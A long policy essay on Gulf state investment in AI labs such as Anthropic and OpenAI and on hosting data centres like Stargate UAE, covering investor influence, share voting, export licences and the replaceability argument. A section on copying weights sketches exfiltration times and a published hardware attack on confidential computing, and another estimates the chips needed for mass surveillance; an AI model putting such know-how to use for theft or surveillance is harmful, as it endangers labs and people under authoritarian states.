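Anthropic first made a decision about Gulf investors when FTX's stake in the company was for sale. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had owned roughly 8% of Anthropic, and its bankruptcy managers had to sell the shares to repay creditors. The American Bazaar cites a 2024 CNBC report that Anthropic would not accept Saudi money. Amodei cited national security, according to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*.

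Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that institutional buyers paid $884 million for FTX's Anthropic shares that year. The largest buyer, according to filings in the bankruptcy, was a company owned by Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, which paid about $500 million. Anthropic had ruled out one Gulf monarchy, but another became a shareholder. The two differ in their relations with Washington and in some of their conduct, but both are authoritarian.

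Abu Dhabi's payment for its Anthropic shares went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic. Abu Dhabi could profit from the shares, but it was not yet helping to pay for Anthropic's models, so it had no funding to withdraw.

### Amodei's memo

In July 2025 Amodei told his staff, in a Slack message that WIRED obtained, that Anthropic planned to seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Futurism called the plan a major reversal, and the company's willingness to ask for Gulf money was one, but Abu Dhabi already owned some of its shares.

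Amodei's main reason was the amount of capital available. He estimated it at $100 billion or more across the Middle East and thought Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier without this money. He admitted that the deals would probably enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside", but he thought a company could hardly operate on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. Any successful company will enrich some bad people, so this is a fair reply to an absolute rule, though a weaker one to someone who objects to a particular government as an investor. Anthropic had refused Saudi money the year before without adopting any such rule.

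He wanted the investment to be "narrowly scoped" and "purely financial", so that it would give outsiders no leverage. By contrast, he opposed large training clusters in the Middle East and sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China because they would hand authoritarian governments part of AI's supply chain. Governments with that hardware could seek military dominance or put pressure on democracies. A shareholder receives neither chips nor weights, so by this reasoning shares are less dangerous than data centres.

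Amodei thought an investor would have some influence even if the terms were limited. Its implicit promise to join future rounds would give it "some soft power", he wrote, and make it a bit harder for Anthropic to resist other requests later. He also worried that the largest sums might be unavailable unless Anthropic agreed to some of those requests. His solution was to see how much money Anthropic could get without agreeing, which he guessed was still many billions, and then to "hold firm if they ask".

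This is the weakest part of the memo. It relies on future executives to refuse requests for favours, which will be hardest when other money is scarce. It also doesn't prevent favours that the company does without being asked. A company could reduce that risk by deciding in advance how it will treat an investor's government and having outsiders check, but WIRED's account of the memo mentions no such plan.

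Under the heading "Erosion of Standards", Amodei explained why Anthropic had urged the US government to block big data centres in the Gulf. Without a central authority to stop them, companies would gain an advantage by becoming ever more entangled with the region's governments. The effort had failed, and he thought the typical rival was now content to move its largest training runs, using five gigawatts of power, to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. He said Anthropic needed to make up some of the resulting disadvantage "while remaining less objectionable".

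The argument has some force if Anthropic would use a place at the frontier better than its rivals would, and if refusing alone would achieve little. But it sets no obvious limit, because "less objectionable" only compares Anthropic with other companies. Each time they lowered their standards, Anthropic could lower its own and still meet the test.

Amodei expected accusations of hypocrisy and discussed them under "Comms Headaches". He called the media and other outside critics "very stupid" about substantive issues. He also argued, more persuasively, that a company can consistently say nobody should be allowed to do something, then reluctantly do it once the policy has failed and everyone else is doing it. In the same way, a driver can vote to ban cars from a city centre and keep driving there after losing the vote. This defence works when the harm comes from many people doing something, but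 not when the act is wrong whatever others do, as some people believe taking a dictator's money is.

Anthropic had campaigned against Gulf data centres, not Gulf shareholders. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* presents the memo alongside Amodei's more general statement that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Selling shares to Abu Dhabi contradicts that statement only if the shares help Abu Dhabi influence those terms.

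Amodei was more comfortable with selling Anthropic's products in the Gulf. He called this "pure positive", with benefits for health and economic development, as long as the company enforced its acceptable use policy and built no data centres there. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, took a similar position in public. He told WIRED that the supply chain of frontier AI should be on American soil and that the company served the Middle East commercially under its usage policy, but he did not mention soft power.

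### The investments that followed

The Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic in September 2025, in a round that valued the company at $183 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. MGX already held shares when it co-led the February 2026 round, and both funds invested again in May. The table lists the main Gulf investments in frontier labs. The sums are for whole rounds unless noted otherwise, because the funds have seldom disclosed their own contributions.

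| Lab | Gulf investor | Investment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mubadala | About $500 million of FTX's shares, 2024 |
| Anthropic | Qatar Investment Authority | $13 billion round, September 2025; $65 billion round, May 2026 |
| Anthropic | MGX | Co-led $30 billion round, February 2026; $65 billion round, May 2026; further shares in the November listing |
| OpenAI | MGX | Co-led $122 billion round, March 2026, its fifth follow-on investment; in talks about the autumn round |
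| xAI | MGX | $20 billion round |

The table's second Qatari investment comes from Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*, and most of its details about MGX come from Varghese (2026), *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. The table is not complete. For example, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a $6 billion round in December 2024, its list of investors included MGX, the Qatari fund, Oman's sovereign wealth fund and Kingdom Holding, a Saudi company in which the Public Investment Fund has a minority stake. Governments outside the Gulf also own shares in these labs. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's May round, and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, took part (GIC, 2026).

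Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed at $97.17. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the fund had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at that price. Even if MGX had paid nothing for its shares, it would have needed about 206 million of them to gain that much. Another block of 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company, so MGX probably owned more than 1%. If it had paid half the closing price on average, it would have held about 412 million shares, probably more than 2% of the company.

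The gain is unrealized until MGX sells. By the next afternoon the share price had fallen to $85, which would have cut the stake's value by at least $2.5 billion. Even so, probably few of Abu Dhabi's technology investments have done so well so quickly. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* that the listing also came while an Emirati delegation was trying to deepen its ties with American companies. A record as an early and generous backer probably helps such a delegation.

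### The charge of a double standard

After the May round, The Intercept accused Anthropic of a double standard for warning about authoritarian AI while taking MGX's money. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said the investment suggested that Anthropic's anti-authoritarian arguments were more "a cynical policy position" than a sincere passion for democracy. Anthropic declined to comment, so its stated reasons are still those in the memo and Nulty's statement.

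Anthropic could plausibly focus on China for reasons unrelated to its investors. China trains leading models of its own and has a powerful army, whereas the UAE depends on American chips, so a policy paper about which countries will lead in AI would naturally concentrate on China. But Anthropic has also said it wants to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries, and that concern applies to the UAE however few models the country trains. The company could answer much of the criticism by discussing Emirati surveillance as openly as Chinese surveillance.

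The Intercept thought that MGX's stake was probably small and its influence limited, so its complaint is mainly about Anthropic's sincerity. Tokson generally supports restricting chip exports to China, as Anthropic does, and a good argument for export controls remains good even if the company making it is hypocritical. In judging whether a sponsor's politics affect what AI does, it matters more whether the investors can change Anthropic's behaviour than whether Anthropic is sincere.

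### Who has the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1*, the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, describes an arrangement that leaves outside investors with almost no power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the company's five classes of shares.

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
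|---|---|---|
| A | The public, including the founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on almost everything, from a single share |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board, from a single share |

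The trust has up to five members, none with a financial interest in the company. They currently include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank in Washington. The founders choose the other board members through their share. Anthropic warned buyers that Class A shares would seldom let them change the result of a vote. A fund with 1% of the Class A shares has about 0.5% of the votes, and the founders could outvote it even if every other public shareholder joined it.

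Two exceptions might one day give public shareholders real power over ordinary decisions, although the trust would still choose most of the directors. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their share of the votes, it is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders' share also disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which again excludes outside investors.

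Amazon and Google show that votes may matter little to a shareholder's influence. They were due to own 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic after the listing, with no ordinary votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). But they also rent chips to Anthropic and resell its models, as Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon has set milestones for part of its own, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. These contracts give both companies strong leverage. Nobody has reported a similar contract between Anthropic and a Gulf fund.

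### Whether Gulf investors have influenced a lab

No Gulf fund is known to have a seat on the board of Anthropic or OpenAI, or the right to send an observer. The funds are more likely to have information rights. Anthropic's listing documents include an investors' rights agreement, and such agreements normally entitle larger investors to regular financial reports until the company lists. Varghese recounts that directors at MGX's October board meeting noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. They could have learned this from the press, and it would not help anyone copy a model. Still, a fund that receives financial reports from several competing labs may understand the industry better than any one of those labs does.

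American law gives foreign funds a reason to stay passive. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, can block foreign investments or impose conditions on them. It can review even a small stake in a company with critical technology or sensitive personal data if the investor gets a board or observer seat, non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology. An investor who gets none of these can usually avoid a review. This law may explain the lack of Gulf directors as much as the labs' caution does. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so it may have reviewed MGX's stakes even though no review is publicly known.

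CFIUS's review of G42's investment in Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, became public because it delayed Cerebras's planned stock market listing. The companies changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared it. But the change did not reduce G42's leverage as a customer, which had provided 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024.

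There is no public evidence that a Gulf investor has changed a frontier lab's models, usage rules or policy positions. The Emirati version of ChatGPT comes closest, but it has an obvious commercial explanation. The Oversight Board found in its tests that Claude refused to write protest flyers against the Saudi crown prince. That is not evidence of investor influence, because the model came out before Anthropic sought Gulf money and it treated Xi Jinping the same way.

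In early 2026 Anthropic resisted pressure from the US government, refusing to drop its limits on the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance even though the Pentagon was an important customer. Fortune (2026) reported that many of its investors backed it, partly because they valued its discipline on such questions. This makes Amodei's promise to hold firm more credible. But that dispute was public and concerned a central principle, and giving in would have damaged the company's reputation. Quietly avoiding criticism of an investor would be much less risky, so the episode is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would resist that temptation.

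Outsiders could look for such effects by comparing how often a lab bans users linked to its investors' governments with how often it bans those linked to other governments, or by checking whether its lobbying on Gulf data centres weakens after a funding round. A lab could make this easier by publishing the requests it receives from shareholders. Without such information, the evidence supports the modest version of the first premise, that sponsorship gives a state some influence. The main evidence for this is that Amodei himself expected it to.

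### Whether a public listing reduces the dependence

A listed company can raise money from millions of people, which should make any single fund less important. Anthropic's public offering raised about $93.5 billion, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company also arranged to sell $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven technology companies, according to *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (EconoTimes, 2026). A fund that supplied $5 billion would have provided about 4% of the combined $119.5 billion. Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer. Investors often ask for more shares than they want, but Anthropic could still have replaced that $5 billion.

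Anthropic was not short of money before the listing either. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. But he puts its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic will pay these bills over several years and partly from revenue, but if its growth slowed, it would need investors again.

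An AI lab might need money from state funds when markets are weak, which is when those funds matter most. In November 2007, as losses on American mortgages mounted, Citigroup sold the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority $7.5 billion of securities that paid 11% interest until they converted into shares. The fund used its strong position to obtain that rate and agreed to have no role in running the bank. It still lost most of its money because Citigroup's share price collapsed before the conversion. A state fund investing in an AI lab in similar trouble could make requests about data centres or models as well as price.

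Once a company is listed, it also can no longer choose its owners. In 2024 Anthropic could object to Saudi Arabia as a buyer of FTX's shares. Now Anthropic cannot stop any fund that American law allows to trade from buying its Class A shares on Nasdaq. The money goes to the previous owner, so Anthropic receives nothing from the fund that it could lose. The fund therefore gains profit and a few votes but hardly any leverage over the company.

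OpenAI remains more exposed because it does not plan to list until 2027, and Deutscher cites a report that it has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres. Until it can sell shares to the public, a fund that can invest $10 billion will be hard to replace. Abu Dhabi is also OpenAI's customer and its future host, so it could withhold its business and hosting as well as further investment.

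## What a state gains by hosting the data centres

Hosting OpenAI's computers gives Abu Dhabi access to them that owning shares in the company does not, because the machines are inside its borders and run on its electricity. A host can shut the machines off, seize them, copy the models stored on them, order their operators to hand over data, or demand some of the computing power in return for a permit. How much a host gains depends partly on whether the data centre trains new models or runs finished ones.

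### Training a model and running one

Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips working together for months. The data centre holds the unfinished weights and usually the training code, which reveals how the company builds its models. If the host state cuts the power, the company can restart from its last saved copy, provided it keeps one abroad. But it also needs another site of similar size, and few exist, so a shut-off could delay its next model by months.

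A company can run a finished model at many sites, each with its own copy of the weights. If one site closes, the company can send users' requests elsewhere within hours, as long as it has spare chips. A host therefore has less leverage over a company that only runs models on its territory. But the host has more opportunity to see what people ask those models, and finished weights are more useful to a thief than half-trained ones.

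### Shutting off or seizing the chips

If the host state cuts the electricity, backup generators can keep a data centre running for a few days at most. An AI company's best protection is to have enough machines in other countries. OpenAI's chief financial officer said in January 2026 that the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, so a 200-megawatt site would have been about a tenth of the total. A company that did its largest training runs at one Gulf site would be far more exposed to a shutoff.

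A host state could send in the police to seize the chips. The foreign operator could then delete the decryption keys remotely, which would make the stored models useless to the host, but the chips would still work. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. The host could load a model with freely downloadable weights and keep the data centre running, if it could find engineers and spare parts.

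If a host state seized the data centres, the United States could refuse to sell it more chips and freeze its American investments. A government that expects to need new chips in three years would therefore lose more than it gained. The threat might not deter a ruler who believed that a few months with very advanced AI would decide who held power. Seizure would also do the most harm in that situation.

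### Ordering staff to hand over data

A host state can use its own law to order a company to hand over users' messages and files. A foreign operator's usual protection is to keep the encryption keys abroad, so that local staff cannot comply. This protects stored data fairly well, but it protects staff less well, because the police can threaten or arrest them until someone abroad gives in.

A host can also promise not to use this power. In 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would allow "data embassies", data centres on Saudi soil that operate under another country's law. Such a promise could reassure investors, but no independent court could hold the king to it, so it would last as long as he thought he would lose more than he gained by breaking it.

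People outside the host country can also be at risk. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the Abu Dhabi site could serve people within 2,000 miles, or up to half the world's population. That area includes India, Pakistan and Egypt, and is home to many people who have fled Gulf governments. OpenAI could protect them by sending their requests to data centres elsewhere, but it would then lose part of the benefit of building in Abu Dhabi.

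### Copying the weights

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief could send it abroad in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the transfer would take more than eleven days and somebody might notice it, but the limit would not stop a person from carrying the model out on a disk.

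Encryption protects a model's weights on disks and in transit, but chips have to decrypt them to do any calculations. Companies therefore increasingly use "confidential computing", in which decryption happens only inside protected hardware. The hardware also sends the owner a signed proof of which software is running. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and could then undermine Nvidia's version of the protection as well. Intel and AMD do not design these features to withstand physical tampering, and a host state can always arrange physical access to the machines.

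Foreign guards, cameras and tamper-evident cabinets would make tampering harder to hide. A lab could also keep its best model at home and run only older or smaller ones in the Gulf, which is the most reliable protection because the best model's weights would not be there to steal. Spies and disloyal employees can steal weights from American data centres too, so hosting adds to an existing risk. But a company that loses control of a building may get it back, whereas once a thief has copied its weights, it can never again have the only copy.

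### Taking a share of the computing power

A host can avoid the risks of seizure and theft by asking for some of the chips as part of the deal. In May 2025 Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement between the US and the UAE covered up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centres there.

A government would need very little of this computing power to monitor its own people. Ten million people say and write about 130 billion tokens a day, so a model would have to read 1.5 million tokens a second to cover everything. A small model that uses 8 billion parameters for each token would need about 16 billion calculations per token. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do roughly 400 trillion useful calculations a second, so it could read 25,000 tokens a second with this model, and 60 H100s could read everything. A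 model fifty times as large would need about 3,000. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE will have the computing power of about 253,000 H100s, so the larger model would use little more than 1% of it.

A few thousand chips would be enough for state surveillance, so hosting a huge data centre campus adds little to a state's capacity for it. The extra computing power matters more for more demanding work, such as training models or running millions of AI agents at once.

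Contracts and export licences can restrict what the host does with its share. An American operator could enforce these terms on machines it runs itself, by checking who its customers are and cutting off those who break the rules. It would have much less power over chips that the state owned and ran in its own building.

### Stargate UAE

The presidents of the UAE and the United States attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt campus, the largest such site outside the United States, with a first data centre of 1 gigawatt. That data centre is called Stargate UAE.

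| Role | Organisation |
|---|---|
| Leads the project and builds the site | G42, through its subsidiary Khazna |
| Owns the chips | Probably G42 |
| Operates the cluster | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Uses the computing power | OpenAI |
| Supplies chips | Nvidia |
| Supplies networking and security equipment | Cisco |
| Further partner | SoftBank |

According to Epoch AI, the chips probably belong to a company that the UAE's national security adviser controls. If so, OpenAI will be renting them from that company. American operators would still run them, which would give OpenAI some protection against day-to-day misuse. OpenAI would have less protection in a dispute, because the owner could end the lease without having to seize anything.

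The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The report puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion, while Epoch AI estimates it at $37.9 billion.

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the first two buildings, which will provide 200 megawatts, were complete. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, engineers were starting to test the buildings' power, cooling and computers before regular use, and Khazna was preparing for the next phase. OpenAI had promised that 200 megawatts would go live in 2026, so the project was close to schedule despite a war. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt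 around January 2028, but its latest satellite image, from November 2025, showed no clear sign of more than two buildings.

### American chip licences

In November 2025 the United States approved chip sales to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. If each chip and the equipment around it draws 2 kilowatts, 35,000 would use about a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts.

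Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which favours exports to the Gulf, raised the idea of publicising them. According to The Cipher Brief, the White House had said that the UAE committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion" in the earlier agreement, but a group of Senate Democrats asked for more scrutiny. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the administration had not yet disclosed crucial terms, and perhaps had not even settled them. Undisclosed conditions may still work, but nobody outside the two governments and the companies can check whether they do.

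The United States relaxed its controls much further in July 2026. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) allows advanced AI chips to go without a licence to the UAE's government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and a list of American companies that includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. The department said it intended to "favorably review" applications involving MGX. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or a separate approval, and restrictions on particular uses and users remain.

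According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, the approval for G42 and Core42 covers chips but not the military and other sensitive goods that the rule opens to the Emirati government. It expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the two companies become American companies or apply again. The Federal Register notice gives no such deadline for government agencies.

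US officials used to be able to delay a shipment to the UAE while they argued about its purpose. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) quotes a former Commerce official who thinks there would no longer be room for that debate. The United States can still revoke the UAE's status, but officials will probably hesitate to break publicly with an ally over anything small. An Emirati ministry that wanted its own chips for surveillance would therefore have no reason to seize OpenAI's.

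The UAE is the only country in its new export category that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes. Saudi Arabia is not in the category, but its AI company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity and was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors in September, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

The rules may keep changing. Combs (2026) reported in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* that the Commerce Department finalised another AI export rule in November.

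### Emirati business with the Trump family

The host can also try to influence the government that controls the licences. In 2025 the UAE firm MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. World Liberty Financial, a company linked to President Trump's family, issues USD1 (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). The issuer of such a currency normally invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4% a year, $2 billion would earn $80 million for each year the coins stayed in circulation.

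The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoun had also agreed, days before Trump took office in 2025, to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the stake when she attacked the July rule, which benefits both of the sheikh's AI companies. World Liberty said Trump had no part in the deal. Trump told reporters he did not know about it and that his sons handled the business, and the White House has denied any conflict of interest.

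No public evidence shows that these payments secured the chips. The Commerce Department gave other reasons for the July rule, including Emirati help in the war against Iran and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, and it might have reached the same decision without the family's business ties. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) found it unclear what the United States got in return. The payments still weaken confidence in the licences as a protection, because they gave the president's family a financial interest in good relations with the people the licences were supposed to restrain.

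### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Microsoft's 2024 deal with the Emirati AI company G42 gave Microsoft more control. Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in exchange for a stake in G42, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. Both companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security.

Smith described some of the terms to Reuters in May 2024. G42 had to check who its customers were and stop Chinese companies from using the data centres to train AI. If it broke the agreement, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London, where the UAE's rulers do not control the outcome. Microsoft was also considering a "vault within a vault", a section of the building where extra physical barriers would protect the chips and weights.

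Microsoft got G42 to remove its Huawei equipment before any large shipment of chips. The chips also needed American licences, and Microsoft planned to run them itself. By contrast, G42 will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE, and neither G42 nor the Emirati government now needs a licence for each purchase. OpenAI may have contractual protections as strong as Microsoft's, but it has not published them.

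But damages would do little against the worst abuses. An arbitrator in London who made G42 pay for a stolen model still could not make the UAE's security services delete it.

### The host becomes a large customer

On 2 November 2026, OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026) describes them using a text from the state news agency. ADNOC, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's models across its operations, and Mubadala will use them to analyse investments. A five-year agreement with Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, covers government, business and education throughout the UAE.

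The fourth agreement is with the Abu Dhabi government, which is translating some of its regulations into a form software can read so AI can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. A pilot is already checking food imports. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, officials keep the final decision and can trace each assessment to the rule behind it (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*).

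Checking food imports has almost nothing to do with repression, and traceable decisions could make officials less arbitrary. There are no reports that the government plans to use the same method for residence visas, but doing so would be more troubling, because most people in the UAE are foreigners who can be made to leave.

The models for ADNOC and the food pilot run on chips inside the UAE. Abu Dhabi has good reason to want this, because it keeps the government's documents out of foreign data centres. Running a model requires its weights, so OpenAI must already have placed the weights of some models in the UAE, even though Stargate UAE has not opened. The risk that someone copies them therefore already exists, though OpenAI has not said which models are there or how it protects them.

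The agreements also add to Abu Dhabi's leverage as an investor and future host. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) notes that OpenAI signed them while regional funds were reportedly discussing its next funding round. OpenAI has some leverage in return, because replacing its models would disrupt an oil company and a government that rely on them.

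### War damage and the plan to spread out

War can shut down a data centre even if the host state keeps its promises. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that hosted American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

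In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and mapped its supposed location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had targeted during the war.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans as a result. The first phase would go ahead with added protection, but the rest would probably become a network of sites across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile campus. Officials were considering air defences, underground buildings and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review.

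Dispersing the data centres would make it harder for one attack to destroy them all. It would also make them less suitable for training, because chips working on the same training run need very fast connections to each other. Separate sites can easily run copies of a finished model, so if the UAE does spread the project out, it may become mainly a place to run models. Foreign companies would also find it harder to inspect sites inside mountains, or to remove their equipment if they fell out with the government.

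The war also tested host states' hope that data centres would make them safer. Semafor's *Gulf states bet on AI investment to secure US backing* quotes the analyst Steven Cook, who called AI "the mother of all insurance policies", on the theory that Washington would defend countries that housed important American technology. The data centres did not deter Iran, and they gave it more American-linked targets. But the July rule suggests that the UAE's relations with Washington came out of the war stronger, so hosting may have benefited the UAE in a different way.

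### The case for building in the Gulf

Companies build in the Gulf mainly because its governments offer land, capital and power and can approve projects quickly. But these advantages have limits. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). The Gulf has also not yet shown that it can build faster than Texas. In Abu Dhabi, workers began clearing land in June 2025 and finished the first two buildings about 18 months later. At Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, the first two buildings were in use about 15 months after work began in June 2024. The war may explain the difference.

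A second reason is rivalry with China. After the United States restricted chip sales to the Gulf in late 2023, Chinese companies offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use, according to ECFR's *Trump’s AI thaw*. A government that buys from an American company at least has to accept that company's usage policy. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the deals could align Gulf technology with American goals. The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China and G42's removal of Huawei equipment support this. But a deal can keep technology away from China without protecting Emiratis from their own government.

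OpenAI describes its programme of partnerships with governments as "rooted in democratic values" and hopes to build a "democratically powered AI network". The programme's first project was Stargate UAE, and the announcement included a promise to make ChatGPT available nationwide. Access to a model that will discuss most subjects is valuable in a country without a free press. But buying AI from a democratic supplier does not make a state democratic, and the announcement included no political commitment by the UAE, such as a promise not to use the models against critics.

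The Emirati case for the deals is more modest. The National's *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026) argues that advanced technology and "reliable government" can reinforce each other. That may well be true of issuing food permits, but an efficient government with no opposition can also be reliable at things its citizens don't want, such as surveillance. Inkstick's *As Trump Embraces AI in the UAE, Human Rights Fall* calls the UAE one of the world's leading digital police states, and RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* warns that Gulf governments could repurpose American AI for surveillance, repression or war.

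### The case against large clusters

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument against building AI clusters in the Gulf in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to train and run AGI on the clusters they were then planning. If those clusters were in a dictatorship, he argued, its rulers could steal the model weights and perhaps pass them to China, or seize the buildings when the race to AGI became intense. Even an unspoken threat of this would give them influence over the technology. He thought America had enough natural gas to power the clusters at home, and that the main obstacles were permits and climate commitments.

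*Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) compares the danger of relying on Gulf data centres to that of America's former dependence on the region's oil. The comparison holds if Gulf sites provide a large share of a lab's computing power, because nobody can replace a gigawatt quickly. It is weaker while they provide a small share, because a lab that loses one site can still use the others.

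Amodei is less worried than Aschenbrenner. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he thought the governments of non-democratic countries that host large data centres but have no frontier lab could in principle seize the data centres and use the AI inside them for their own ends. But he considered this a smaller danger than China, because running advanced models does not give a country the ability to develop better ones. This fits his earlier memo, in which he objected to Gulf training clusters but welcomed Gulf customers.

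The distinction between running and developing models may not last, because a site that runs models today could use the same chips to train them tomorrow. In three months of nothing but training, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could do about 8 × 10²⁶ calculations, roughly forty times the usual estimate for training GPT-4. A host that seized the site would still lack a frontier lab's engineers and methods. But if the stolen models could do much of the research, the host would need fewer engineers, and Amodei's reason for treating hosts as a lesser danger would weaken as AI improved.

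The objections are therefore much stronger for some projects than for others. A small site that runs older models for local customers gives the host little it could not buy elsewhere. A gigawatt site that holds a lab's best weights would give an authoritarian government something it could not otherwise get, and the lab would depend on that government's restraint when the weights were most valuable.

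## Whether refusing the money or the deal changes the outcome

If a company turns down a gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, a competitor may build there instead. The replaceability argument is that refusing a deal achieves little because someone else will accept it. This is often partly true, and a simple calculation shows to what extent.

### The calculation

Let H be the harm that the company's own deal would do, p the probability that a rival steps in if the company refuses, and W the harm that the rival's deal would do. On average, refusing averts

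H − p × W.

Suppose the deal would do 100 units of harm and a rival would take it on the same terms with probability 0.8. Refusing then averts an expected 20 units. If the rival would accept worse terms, for example by dropping a ban on surveillance, its deal might do 150 units of harm, and refusing would add an expected 20. If the rival needed a year to get ready, its deal might do only 80 units of harm, and refusing would avert an expected 36.

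In 2016, when critics wanted to stop British arms sales to Saudi Arabia, foreign secretary Boris Johnson said that other Western countries would happily fill the gap, with less respect for humanitarian law. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) quote him in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* and warn that such claims may often be excuses.

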